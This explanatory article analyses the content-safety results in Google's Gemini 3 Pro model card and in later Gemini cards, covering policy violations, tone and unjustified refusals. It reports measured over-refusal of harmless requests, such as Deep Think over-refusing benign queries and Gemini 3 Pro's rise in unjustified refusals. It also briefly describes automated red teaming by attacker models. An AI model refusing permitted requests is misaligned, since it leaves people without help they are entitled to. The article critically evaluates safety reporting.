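# Safety evaluation and content policy results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card

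## The model card and its safety section

Google released the AI model Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It accepts text, images, audio and video, up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and answers in text. It is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. Google trained it as a new model instead of adapting an older one, and at launch called it its most advanced model for complex tasks. People could use it in the Gemini app and in the AI mode of Google's search engine, and developers could build it into their own products. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

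Google publishes a model card with releases like Gemini 3 Pro, a public document on the model's design, intended use, limits and test results. Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, has 28 entries for Gemini models alone on its *Model cards* index page. The cards are meant to be brief. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) distinguishes them from the company's longer technical reports, which it compares to academic papers.

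Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is eight pages long, and most of it covers training data, hardware, benchmark scores and intended uses. About two pages, under the heading "Ethics and Content Safety", cover what the model writes, including whether it produces hate speech or dangerous instructions and whether it refuses requests it could safely have answered. The card's other safety table, headed "Frontier Safety", covers capabilities for severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These capabilities are a separate question from content policy and are the subject of Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*.

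Google put the card online twice that day. It withdrew the first version from the official address, but someone saved a copy, with a note timed at 13:16 Central European Time that the release version would probably replace it within hours. The early text of Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) differs slightly from the final one. It describes the data for the later stages of training differently and doesn't mention Deep Think, an optional mode for harder problems. The content-safety table has the same figures in both versions.

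### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Publishing the card on launch day was a change from the spring. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 with no card at all, and by early April critics were accusing it of breaking its word. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, an article for the magazine Fortune, traced the charge to three public commitments:

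- At the White House in July 2023, Google pledged to publish a report for each major public release more powerful than the state of the art. The report was to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.
- After the G7 meeting in Hiroshima that October, it signed up to a voluntary code that includes public reporting on the capabilities and limits of advanced systems.
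- In Seoul in May 2024, it made similar promises again, and added one to explain what part outsiders such as governments play in assessing its models.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the two reporters on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later the company had still not published a model card. The spokesperson also did not say whether British or American government evaluators had received the model.

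Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the preview. In it, Google explained that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank. He called the documentation "meager" and evidence of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He said the lack of detail on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, suggested that Google had released the model before it finished testing. He also said Google might have decided to withhold its results until a model reached all users. Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged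 on its commitments was "inaccurate".

Who was right depends partly on what counts as a release. The pledges, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, describe what a report should contain but set no deadline, so Google could argue that a preview did not yet require one. But Google was promoting the preview as its most capable model and offering it widely to American college students, which weakens that argument. Bankston had the better case on content, because the White House pledge says reports should include the results of adversarial testing, and he could not find them in the card. His guess that testing was unfinished has less support. The spokesperson had claimed that both development tests and "assurance evaluations" took place before release, and neither article contains evidence to the contrary.

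The complaint about timing does not apply to Gemini 3 Pro, but the complaint about lack of detail partly does. Google says the new card contains more essential information than earlier ones, but the additions it highlights cover training data, distribution and intended uses, not safety results. The card does include red-teaming findings this time, in one paragraph of prose.

### The six policies

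Content safety needs a standard to test against, and Google's is a list of six kinds of harmful content that Gemini should not generate. A response that falls under one of them is a policy violation. The card has them in this order:

1. Material related to the sexual abuse and exploitation of children.
2. Hate speech, for example dehumanizing the members of a protected group.
3. Dangerous content, for example promoting suicide or giving instructions for activities that could cause harm in the real world.
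4. Harassment, for example encouraging violence against people.
5. Sexually explicit content.
6. Medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus.

That is nearly the full text. The card gives no example for three of the six policies, and it doesn't discuss borderline cases, where most of the difficulty lies, such as a novel with a violent scene or a nurse's question about overdoses. Google introduces the list with the word "including", so the card may leave out other policies. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) adds that the company develops its policies with internal and external experts.

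The six content policies describe the model's own output, and the safety tests measure that output against them. They are separate from the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which the card also mentions and which binds the people and companies who use the model. That policy forbids using the model for misinformation, for instance, while the six content policies cover misinformation only when the false claim is medical.

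### Four kinds of testing

Google names four activities by which it checked the model, and describes the list as incomplete.

Development evaluations run throughout and after training so that the team can see how the model is changing. Some rely on human judges. In others, software, usually another language model, grades the model's responses to a set of prompts. Automation makes it practical to give two models the same prompts and compare their scores, which is how Google produced the figures in its results table. However, the automated grader passes some bad responses and flags some harmless ones.

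In human red teaming, specialists from outside the development team look for weaknesses in the model. This separation matters because developers tend to test for problems they have already thought of. The testers work from the six policies and from what Google calls "desiderata", the qualities it wants in a response beyond the absence of harm.

Automated red teaming uses software to attack the model. Google describes it as dynamic, in contrast to its static evaluations, and as a way to probe the model at a scale human testers could not reach. It covers security as well as content. The card has no separate results for it.

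The last item, ethics and safety reviews, took place before the release. Google describes them in one line and doesn't say who carried them out or what would have led the reviewers to hold the model back.

The model card's list of evaluations omits assurance evaluations, which Google's spokesperson had mentioned in April 2025. These are internal tests for release decisions, run outside the development team on prompts that the team has not seen. They would be stronger evidence than development tests, because the team cannot tune the model to unseen prompts. Google calls its list incomplete, so the omission does not show that the company skipped these tests for Gemini 3 Pro.

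### The results table

Google reports the automated results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table below keeps the row names and figures as printed and shortens the descriptions.

| Evaluation | What it measures | Gemini 3 Pro vs. Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text to Text Safety | Compliance with the safety policies, text prompts | -10.4% |
| Multilingual Safety | The same, across several languages | +0.2% (non-egregious) |
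| Image to Text Safety | The same, for prompts with images | +3.1% (non-egregious) |
| Tone | How objective the model sounds when it refuses | +7.9% |
| Unjustified-refusals | Handling of borderline prompts while staying safe | +3.7% (non-egregious) |

Google labels a worse result "non-egregious" when it did not judge the flagged responses severe. The original model card prints improvements in green and regressions in red. A copy without the colors loses that information, and the plus and minus signs cannot replace it, because an increase is an improvement in some rows and a regression in others.

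Google says Gemini 3 Pro outperforms its predecessor on safety and tone "while keeping unjustified refusals low". Google also ran its safety evaluations with Deep Think switched on and found the results consistent with the original assessment, but it gives no separate figures for that mode.

### Earlier and later cards

Google measures each new model against an older one, so following a result over time requires several cards and the baseline for each. The changes cannot simply be added up from card to card, because Google keeps revising its tests. It warns in the Gemini 3 Pro card that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

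For the 2.5 generation the broadest comparison is in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report that the company had promised in April. There Google sets the 2.5 models against their 2.0 and 1.5 counterparts, and finds that safety held steady while helpfulness and general tone improved dramatically. The cards that matter for comparison with Gemini 3 Pro are these:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro, April to June 2025. After the first card of 16 April came a revision on 9 May, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, which separates two versions of the model, one from March and one from May. The latest update dates from 27 June.
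- Gemini 2.5 Flash, June 2025. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* covers the lighter model of the same generation.
- Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025.
- Gemini 3 Flash, 17 December 2025. The baseline in Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* is Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026. The baseline in Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* is Gemini 3 Pro.

In the last two, Google refers readers back to the Gemini 3 Pro card for policies, limitations and mitigations instead of repeating them, so the November 2025 text is still important despite its age. The September 2026 card for Gemini 3.8 Flash links to the 3.7 Flash card for how Google tests content safety, and from there a reader has to go back through the cards for 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash to reach the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

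Later model cards also use the five-row table. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), from May, has the same rows in the same order, but with Gemini 3 Flash as the baseline and blue and orange instead of green and red. By August the format was clearer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, which uses Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* as its baseline, marks the figures as percentage points ("pp") and labels each row with the direction that counts as better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) keeps both changes, with 3.7 Flash as the baseline. Its multilingual row reads "+5.4pp" and "Lower is better", so readers can tell without the colours that the result got worse. The tone row now covers the model's responses, whereas the Gemini 3 Pro version covered only refusals.

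In October 2026, Google published the much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Its first ninety pages cover mitigations, weapons and cyberattack risks, harmful manipulation, safeguards against misuse, loss of control and the model's alignment. These pages are a greatly expanded counterpart to the 2025 "Frontier Safety" table, and none of their headings covers the six content policies or unjustified refusals.

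## Policy violations in text, other languages and images

Three of the five rows in the results table measure how often the model's responses break one of the six content policies. The text prompts are probably in English, because Google labels the equivalent row "EN" in its technical report on Gemini 2.5. Google doesn't name the languages in the multilingual test. A prompt in the image test could be a photo of cleaning products with a question about mixing them. Gemini 3 Pro also accepts audio and video, but the table has no row for either.

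### Signs and percentage points

A minus sign means fewer violations in these rows, which show -10.4% for text, +0.2% for the multilingual test and +3.1% for images. The model card doesn't state this. Google introduces the scores as an increase or decrease "in performance", which taken literally would make -10.4% a large decline. The only written rule about signs is a footnote on tone and instruction following, and the table no longer has an instruction-following row.

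The 2.5 cards were clearer about which direction was better. In April 2025 Google explained that a decrease meant a lower violation rate than the older model's, and the May update said this meant the model broke rules less often. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), from June, explains both increases and decreases. The explanation was gone by November, but the labels in the Gemini 3 Pro table fit the same rule. Both plus signs in the safety rows are labelled "non-egregious", which would make no sense if they marked improvements. By July 2026 Google had added "Lower is better" labels, which appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026).

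Google gives the scores as an "absolute percentage" increase or decrease, which means a change in percentage points. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had broken a policy on 20% of the text prompts (a made-up figure), a fall of 10.4 points would put Gemini 3 Pro at 9.6%, while a relative fall of 10.4% would put it at 17.9%. The word "absolute" suggests points, and the July 2026 cards confirm this. In the one for Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, Google DeepMind keeps the sentence about absolute percentages and heads the column "percentage point increase/decrease".

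Google doesn't publish the violation rates themselves. If the published changes are in percentage points, they imply two minimum rates, because a rate can't go below zero. The automated grader must have flagged at least 10.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses to the text prompts and at least 3.1% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses in the image evaluation. Both minimums include any harmless responses that the grader flagged by mistake.

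### Test prompts and ordinary use

Google builds its safety tests around its policies, so the prompts have to give the model some chance of breaking them. A failure rate of one in ten on such a test is less alarming than the same rate would be in the Gemini app, which the test doesn't measure. If one ordinary request in a thousand resembled the test prompts, and the model failed on 10% of those, it would break a policy once in 10,000 requests. Both of those rates are invented for illustration, and Google doesn't publish the real figures.

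The technical report on Gemini 2.5 shows how much a violation rate depends on the prompts. For its automated red teaming, Google had other Gemini models write attacks in everyday language. Software scored each exchange, and the attacking models used the scores to improve their next attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the dangerous-content policy 24.3% of the time, against 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a gap of 19.2 points. On the report's fixed English text prompts, which cover all the policies, the gap between the two models was 0.9 points. In the assurance evaluations, which used a different set of prompts, Google describes the overall violation rates as low.

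### What the figures leave out

The Gemini 3 Pro table has no violation rates, no number of prompts, no margins of error and no results by policy.

Without the starting rate, readers can't tell how large an improvement -10.4 points is. A fall from 12% to 1.6% would remove 87% of the violations, while a fall from 60% to 49.6% would remove 17%. The lack of results by policy may matter more, because the total would also be -10.4 if sexually explicit responses fell by 12 points and dangerous instructions rose by 1.6. Similarly, if the multilingual test covered ten languages equally, +0.2 could mean a two-point rise in one language and no change in the other nine.

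The number of prompts matters because chance alone makes two scores differ. A second set of prompts of the same kind would give slightly different rates even if neither model changed. For two models with violation rates p₁ and p₂, each tested on n separate prompts, the usual 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

With 1,000 prompts per model and both rates near 10%, this comes to about 2.6 points. On that assumption:

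- The multilingual change of +0.2 is noise. To detect a difference that small, Google would need about 173,000 prompts per model.
- The image change of +3.1 is only just outside the margin, so it is barely distinguishable from no change.
- The text change of -10.4 is four times the margin. If the rates were 15.2% and 4.8%, which average 10%, the margin would still be 2.6 points.

Only the image result depends on the guess about the number of prompts. With 250 prompts per model, the margin would be 5.3 points and the +3.1 change could easily be due to chance, while with 4,000 the margin would be 1.3 points and the regression would be clear. The margin also shrinks if both models answer the same prompts, since some chance variation then cancels out, and it grows if many prompts are near copies of one another. It doesn't cover errors by the automated grader, which would produce a false difference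 with any number of prompts if it consistently misread one model's style.

### Does Gemini 3 Pro outperform 2.5 Pro on safety?

The table's results for text prompts support Google's claim that the new model "outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro across both safety and tone". The claim is harder to defend for safety as a whole, because the model did worse on two of the three safety tests. The three changes average -2.4 points, which is an improvement, but that average treats the tests as equally important, and Google doesn't say how it weighs them. A fair summary would have been that the model is much better on text, about the same in other languages and possibly worse on images.

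Google says it expects some variation in automated results, so it reviews the flagged content by hand. It reports that the losses in the two worse rows were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious".

Google doesn't say how many of the losses were false positives, meaning harmless responses, and how many were "not egregious". The image regression might not exist if nearly all were false positives, but it is real but mild if most were "not egregious". Even a high share of false positives wouldn't rule out a regression, because the grader presumably made similar mistakes with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a fair correction would remove them from both scores. The review also starts from content the grader has flagged, so it can't identify bad responses that the grader passed.

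Another reason to be careful with the sentence is that Google repeats it across model cards whatever the results, so it is weak evidence about Gemini 3 Pro in particular. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) includes it even though all five rows improved. The sentence could still be true there if "losses" means individual bad responses rather than worse rows. The "non-egregious" labels are better evidence because Google attaches them to specific results.

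The 2.5 Flash card of June 2025 had a longer and more useful version of the same sentence. Google DeepMind added that the losses were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative purposes such as historical fiction. It said they occurred because newer models were more willing to take on prompts that older ones had wrongly refused. In the technical report, Google also said it had seen no increase in violations outside those contexts.

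Google uses the phrase "not egregious" in the Gemini 3 Pro card without saying which policies the flagged image responses broke or what users had asked for. Those details would let readers form their own view, since many people would accept a bigoted speech by a villain in a historical novel but almost nobody would accept instructions for suicide.

### One model, two sets of scores

In spring 2025, Google published two sets of scores for the same model, which are the best evidence of how much these figures depend on the test. The April card for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers the March version. In May, Google added a newer version and published new scores for the March version alongside it. Both sets use Gemini 1.5 Pro as the baseline.

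| Evaluation | March version, April card | March version, May card | May version, May card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to Text Safety | -3.6 | -7.0 | -8.6 |
| Multilingual Safety | -2.1 | -2.14 | -1.87 |
| Image to Text Safety | -4.2 | -0.8 | -2.8 |
| Tone | +5.7 | +5.7 | +7.9 |
| Instruction Following | +12.6 | +4.3 | +10.9 |

Between the April and May cards, the March version's advantage on text nearly doubled, its advantage on images shrank by four fifths, and its gain in instruction following fell by two thirds, although neither the model nor the baseline had changed. Google says it computed the May results with "new and improved evaluations", and describes its continuing work on the tests as refining the automated grader and updating the prompts. The tone figure is identical in both cards and the multilingual figure differs only by an added decimal place, so Google may not have changed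 those two tests.

Some of these changes could be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts per model and rates near 10%, the difference between two separate measurements has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, and the text and image figures each changed by 3.4 points. The instruction-following figure changed by 8.3 points, which is too much to be chance on 1,000 pass-or-fail prompts, whatever the underlying rate.

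Comparing figures across the two cards can reverse a result. The May card, which scores both versions on one test, shows that the update improved the model's image result by two points. Comparing the March version's figure from the April card (-4.2) with the May version's figure from the May card (-2.8) would instead suggest that the update made the model worse with images.

For the same reason, adding up the changes reported in successive cards doesn't work. Suppose one card gives the change from model A to model B, and the next gives the change from B to C. The sum equals the change from A to C only if B has the same score in both cards. When Google changes the test in between, B has two different scores, and the difference between them is included in the total.

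The technical report makes the problem plainer still. For a later version of 2.5 Pro, again compared with 1.5 Pro, Google reports -0.9 points for English text, -3.5 for other languages and +1.8 for images. It notes that it had recently updated the two text tests to widen their safety coverage. It has no such note for images, so the move to a plus sign there may come from the model. Anyone who wants the total change from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro therefore has several starting points:

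| Source for the step from 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro | Text, after adding -10.4 | Images, after adding +3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| April card | -14.0 | -1.1 |
| May card, March version | -17.4 | +2.3 |
| Technical report | -11.3 | +4.9 |

The image total is positive in one document and negative in another. None of these totals is a measurement. Google also doesn't say which version of 2.5 Pro it compared with Gemini 3 Pro.

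If Google ran the same test on both models, as the comparison implies, the -10.4 for text is a real improvement on that test. But its size could have been quite different on the previous or next version. A result as small as +3.1 is less certain, because the change of tests in spring 2025 moved the image figure by more than that.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and later models

Google compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026 and found almost no difference, with changes of +0.10 points for text, +0.11 for the multilingual test and -0.33 for images. Google labels the two increases non-egregious. An increase of 0.10 points is one extra flagged response per 1,000 prompts. In the summary, Google reuses its earlier wording that the new model "outperforms" the old one across safety and tone, but a few lines later it calls the results "consistent with" those for Gemini 3 Pro, which fits the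 figures much better.

If the grader marks each response pass or fail, the 0.10-point change in the text figure implies at least about 950 prompts, because the result can't change by less than one response. The assumption of 1,000 is therefore reasonable as a minimum for that test, though Google may have used a different number in November.

The later cards with the same three safety rows cover the lighter Flash and Flash-Lite models. All figures are in percentage points.

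| Model and baseline | Date | Text | Multilingual | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Flash-Lite vs. 2.5 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | -1.18 | -1.84 | -21.7 |
| 3.5 Flash vs. 3 Flash | May 2026 | -3.9 | -2.6 | 0 |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite vs. 3.1 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | -8.14 | -0.92 | 0 |
| 3.6 Flash vs. 3.5 Flash | July 2026 | -1.35 | -5.45 | 0 |
| 3.7 Flash vs. 3.6 Flash | August 2026 | +1.17 | -0.48 | 0 |
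| 3.8 Flash vs. 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | -0.4 | +5.4 | 0 |

In March, Google DeepMind reported a fall of 21.7 points on the image test, which means that the grader had flagged more than a fifth of the older model's responses. Since the 3.5 Flash card in May, all five image results have shown zero change. If the models were still failing on a tenth of the prompts, five exact ties in a row would be very unlikely, since each would have about a 3% chance with 1,000 separate prompts per model. The newer models probably pass nearly the whole test. If so, it can no longer measure improvement, and Google would need harder prompts to find the remaining weaknesses.

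Google's summaries have become more careful. Google DeepMind says only that 3.7 Flash "performs similarly" to its predecessor on safety and tone. It uses the same phrase for 3.8 Flash, but also acknowledges that safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly".

"Slightly" understates a rise of 5.4 points, which is larger than the image regression in the Gemini 3 Pro card and twice the margin in the 1,000-prompt example. Readers also can't tell how severe the extra violations were, because in July 2026 Google stopped labeling individual rows "non-egregious".

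## Unjustified refusals and tone

Google also tests how often its models refuse requests they should have answered, and the tone of the refusals, because a model that refused every request would never break a content policy but would be useless. The last two rows of the results table cover these tests.

A refusal is unjustified if the model could have answered within the policies. For example, a parent might ask how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. The question involves child poisoning, but a pharmacist would answer it, and so should the model. A refusal is justified if someone asks how to give a relative a fatal dose without anyone noticing.

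Partial answers are harder to classify. If a thriller writer asks for a poisoning scene with a working recipe, the model could write the scene and leave out the recipe. Google endorses this approach in the Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model card, describing the intended behavior as "fulfilling as much as possible without violating policy". But if the model told the worried parent only which symptoms to watch for, it would withhold harmless information without technically refusing. Google doesn't explain how its grader scores such a response.

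Google calls its test prompts "borderline" and publishes none of them, but research papers show how people build such prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse more selectively, describes pairs of prompts on a single topic. The model should answer the prompt that asks for facts, history or an explanation, and refuse the one that asks for something like propaganda, incitement or demeaning content.

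XSTest, a public test, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses it with grading software that judges refusal and harm separately, since a response that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily complied. Google reports a single figure for borderline prompts, which it describes as the ability to respond to them "while remaining safe". An unsafe answer might therefore also count as a failure, although the row's name suggests that only refusals do.

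### What +3.7% means

The figure for Gemini 3 Pro is +3.7%, labeled "non-egregious". This almost certainly means that unjustified refusals rose by 3.7 percentage points, which is a regression. Google never states this, so the regression is an inference that the color of the figure in the original PDF would confirm or refute.

The row can also be read the opposite way, because Google describes it as measuring an "ability to respond", and more of an ability is normally better. The phrase "in performance", which Google applies to all the scores, also supports this reading. If this reading is right, the share of borderline prompts that Gemini 3 Pro answered was 3.7 points higher than its predecessor's.

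The evidence from other cards is against it:

- In this row the "non-egregious" label, which marks worse results, appears only on plus signs, on Gemini 3 Pro's +3.7 and on the +0.8 in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026).
- Google reports -10.4 for Gemini 3 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026) has -14.41. Neither figure has the label, and both cards describe unjustified refusals as low. If a minus sign were bad here, Google would have let two very large regressions pass without comment.
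- The "Lower is better" labels that Google DeepMind added in July 2026 cover this row too, and its name and description had not changed.

The July label is the best evidence. It would mislead only if Google had reversed the scale after November 2025, which the two large minus figures from the intervening months make unlikely. The missing labels are weaker evidence by themselves, because Google has sometimes left the label off a bad result, such as a 1.55-point rise in multilingual violations for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

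The meaning of "non-egregious" is less clear for a refusal. Google says its reviewers check flagged content for "egregious or dangerous material", and a refusal would hardly ever contain any. The label could mean that the model refused only prompts that came close to violating policy, or that the refusals would harm nobody. It could also have been carried over from the safety rows out of habit. The parent in the example couldn't tell from any of these readings whether Gemini 3 Pro would answer.

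### How large is the rise?

Google says Gemini 3 Pro's rate of unjustified refusals is low but, as with violations, doesn't publish the figure. It could be anything from 3.7% upward. Calling the rate low doesn't narrow that range, because Google says the same of Gemini 3 Flash, whose rate fell by 10.4 points.

Whether the 3.7-point rise is statistically significant also depends on the missing refusal rate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reports a change of -0.08 points in this row, which implies at least about 1,180 prompts if the grader marks each response pass or fail. With that many prompts per model and refusal rates near 10%, the usual 95% margin is 2.4 points, so the rise would be significant. With rates near 30%, which are possible on a test made up of prompts chosen to provoke refusals, the margin is 3.7 points and the result would be borderline.

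### The row it replaced

In the Gemini 2.5 model cards, this row of the table was "instruction following", the ability to do what the user asks while remaining safe, and a positive score was an improvement. The new row's description also ends in "while remaining safe", so readers could easily assume that a positive score is good here too and mistake +3.7 for progress.

The footnotes to the Gemini 3 Pro table make the mistake even easier. One gives the rule for an instruction-following row that is missing from the table, and another says the types of evaluation have stayed the same since earlier cards. Both footnotes also appear in the 2.5 Deep Think card, where they fit the table, so Google probably copied them without updating them. Google was also careless with these notes in the later 3.5 Flash card, where the text says improvements are blue and regressions orange, but a footnote says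 they are green and yellow.

The new row is also narrower. The Deep Think card says Google counts refusals of benign requests as instruction-following losses, but a model can also fail to follow an instruction in other ways, such as by answering a different question. A ten-point loss in the old row is therefore not equivalent to a ten-point rise in unjustified refusals. The new row would be a better measure of whether a model refuses too much if Google explained it.

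### Tone

Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.9 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on tone, which is an improvement. The test grades how objective the model sounds when it refuses. For example, a refusal with a poor tone might tell a novelist that violence is never acceptable and that they should reflect on their motives. A better refusal would briefly say what the model won't write and offer to do the rest.

In June 2025, Google DeepMind listed tone as the main safety limitation of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It said the model could come across as "preachy", even though its tone was measurably better than that of earlier Flash models.

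The tone score doesn't measure how often a model refuses. Google doesn't define its unit, but suppose it is the percentage of refusals that the grader finds objective. A model that refuses 100 prompts, 60 of them in an objective tone, scores 60%. If its successor refuses 200 prompts, 136 of them in an objective tone, it scores 68%. The tone result would then be +8, even though the newer model refuses twice as many prompts and gives 64 preachy refusals, up from 40.

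The score can change even if the model words its refusals the same way. If the first model started answering 20 of the prompts it used to refuse with a lecture, 60 of its remaining 80 refusals would be objective, and its score would rise to 75%. Gemini 3 Pro's better tone benefits the people it refuses, but it doesn't offset the rise in unjustified refusals.

### Fewer violations or fewer refusals

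If a model refuses every request that looks riskier than some cutoff, lowering the cutoff prevents more violations but causes more unjustified refusals, and raising it does the reverse. To improve on both, the model has to get better at distinguishing harmful requests from those that only look harmful, or at answering only the safe part of a request.

Google's cards contain examples of all three outcomes. The figures below are in percentage points. In the last column, a positive number is good for instruction following but bad for refusals.

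| Model and baseline | Text violations | Multilingual violations | Image violations | Tone | Instruction following or refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash, April preview, vs. 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | -0.49 | +9.6 | +10.1 | Instruction following +30.1 |
| 2.5 Flash, general release, vs. 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | +12.7 | Instruction following +33.5 |
| 2.5 Deep Think vs. 2.5 Pro | -16.3 | -1.0 | +2.1 | +16.3 | Instruction following -9.9 |
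| 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro | -10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +7.9 | Unjustified refusals +3.7 |
| 3 Flash vs. 2.5 Flash | -3.1 | +0.1 | -2.3 | +3.8 | Unjustified refusals -10.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with user requests far more often than before, but it also broke the content policies more often. The press criticized the preview's figures in spring 2025. Google defended the results in the June card, saying that the violations were mostly mild and that the model made fewer unjustified refusals.

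That defense is plausible up to a point, because a fictional villain's bigoted speech can count both as a gain in instruction following and as a hate-speech violation. Google also reports that 2.5 Flash did about as well as 2.0 Flash in its assurance evaluations, which use prompts kept from the development team. But the general release in June had higher violation figures than the preview that people had complained about, with text violations 8.7 points above the baseline instead of 4.1. Part of that difference may come from changes to the tests, since Google doesn't say whether it retested the preview.

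Gemini 2.5 Deep Think changed in the opposite direction. Text violations fell by 16.3 points, and instruction following fell by 9.9. Google acknowledged directly above the table that the model "sometimes over-refuses benign queries".

Gemini 3 Flash had fewer text and image violations than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its rate of unjustified refusals was 10.4 points lower. The 0.1-point rise in the multilingual row is too small to matter. So the trade-off between violations and unjustified refusals isn't inevitable, at least when the older model has enough room for improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash did, since it must have wrongly refused at least 10.4% of the borderline prompts.

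Gemini 3 Pro's results look like a milder version of Deep Think's. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models did much better on text safety, slightly worse on image safety and better on tone, but were less willing to help. The comparison is rough because the measure of willingness to help changed between the two model cards, and Google may have used different versions of 2.5 Pro. The simplest explanation for Gemini 3 Pro's text result is that the model became more cautious, perhaps with better judgment too. Caution doesn't explain the image result, since violations rose there.

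Google built 3 Flash on 3 Pro, yet 3 Flash improved on refusals while 3 Pro got worse. This could be because 3 Flash was compared with 2.5 Flash and 3 Pro with 2.5 Pro. If 2.5 Pro wrongly refused 6% of the prompts and 2.5 Flash 20% (both figures are invented), then 3 Pro would be at 9.7% and 3 Flash at 9.6%.

Whether Gemini 3 Pro's reduction in policy violations justifies its additional needless refusals depends on what people ask. Suppose that, of 10,000 ordinary requests, 200 are borderline but harmless and 10 are harmful. If the test results carry over, the new model would wrongly refuse about seven more requests than its predecessor and commit about one fewer policy violation. Most people would accept seven needless refusals to prevent one set of dangerous instructions, but many adults would not accept them to prevent a mildly explicit love scene. Without results for each policy, readers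 can't tell which kinds of violations became less common.

### Refusals and tone in later models

Google has published both rows for at least six later models besides 3 Flash, again in percentage points:

| Model and baseline | Date | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Pro vs. 3 Pro | February 2026 | +0.02 | -0.08 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite vs. 2.5 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | +14.59 | -14.41 |
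| 3.5 Flash vs. 3 Flash | May 2026 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash vs. 3.5 Flash | July 2026 | -3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash vs. 3.6 Flash | August 2026 | -0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash vs. 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro barely reversed its predecessor's rise in unjustified refusals. The rate fell by 0.08 percentage points, or less than one response in a thousand.

The Flash models have drifted slightly toward more refusals. Each of the last four increases is small enough to be chance, but if nothing had really changed and Google ran a fresh test each time, four increases in a row would happen only about one time in sixteen. In July Google DeepMind said it had trained 3.6 Flash to minimize refusals "for beneficial uses" while strengthening the safeguards against help with weapons and cyberattacks. Such training may have kept the increase small. Google DeepMind describes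 unjustified refusals as "low" for both 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, without giving a rate for either.

Tone worsened for the first time in this series with 3.6 Flash. Google acknowledged "slight regressions" and said they did not affect the model's overall safety. That is reasonable, since a refusal in a preachy tone still withholds the requested content.

### Outside tests

*Safety for Whom?* (2026), which shares its main title with the paper on selective refusals but is a separate study, tested Gemini 3 Flash and other models as assistants that work from the user's own point of view. With audio input, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests varied more by type of harm than any other model's. The rate was 28.2 points below its own average for physical harm and 17.2 points above it for psychological harm.

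These results can't confirm or contradict the figures for Gemini 3 Pro, which is a different model, and some of the study's categories, such as privacy, are not among Google's six policies. But the results vary enough to suggest that a single total, such as Google's -10.4 for text, could be misleading.

An outside check on the refusal figure would need a large set of harmless prompts. On the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a rise of 3.7 points is about nine extra refusals. If both models refused about 10% of the time, the margin of error would be 5.3 points, so a test of that size could easily miss the change.

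## Human red teaming, child safety, mitigations and stated limits

Google reports the human red teaming of Gemini 3 Pro in one paragraph, without figures. Specialists from outside the development team did the testing and reported their main findings to the developers. On content safety, Google saw "similar or improved" performance compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The testers also looked at more problems outside the strict policies than they had for 2.5 Pro, and found "no egregious concerns".

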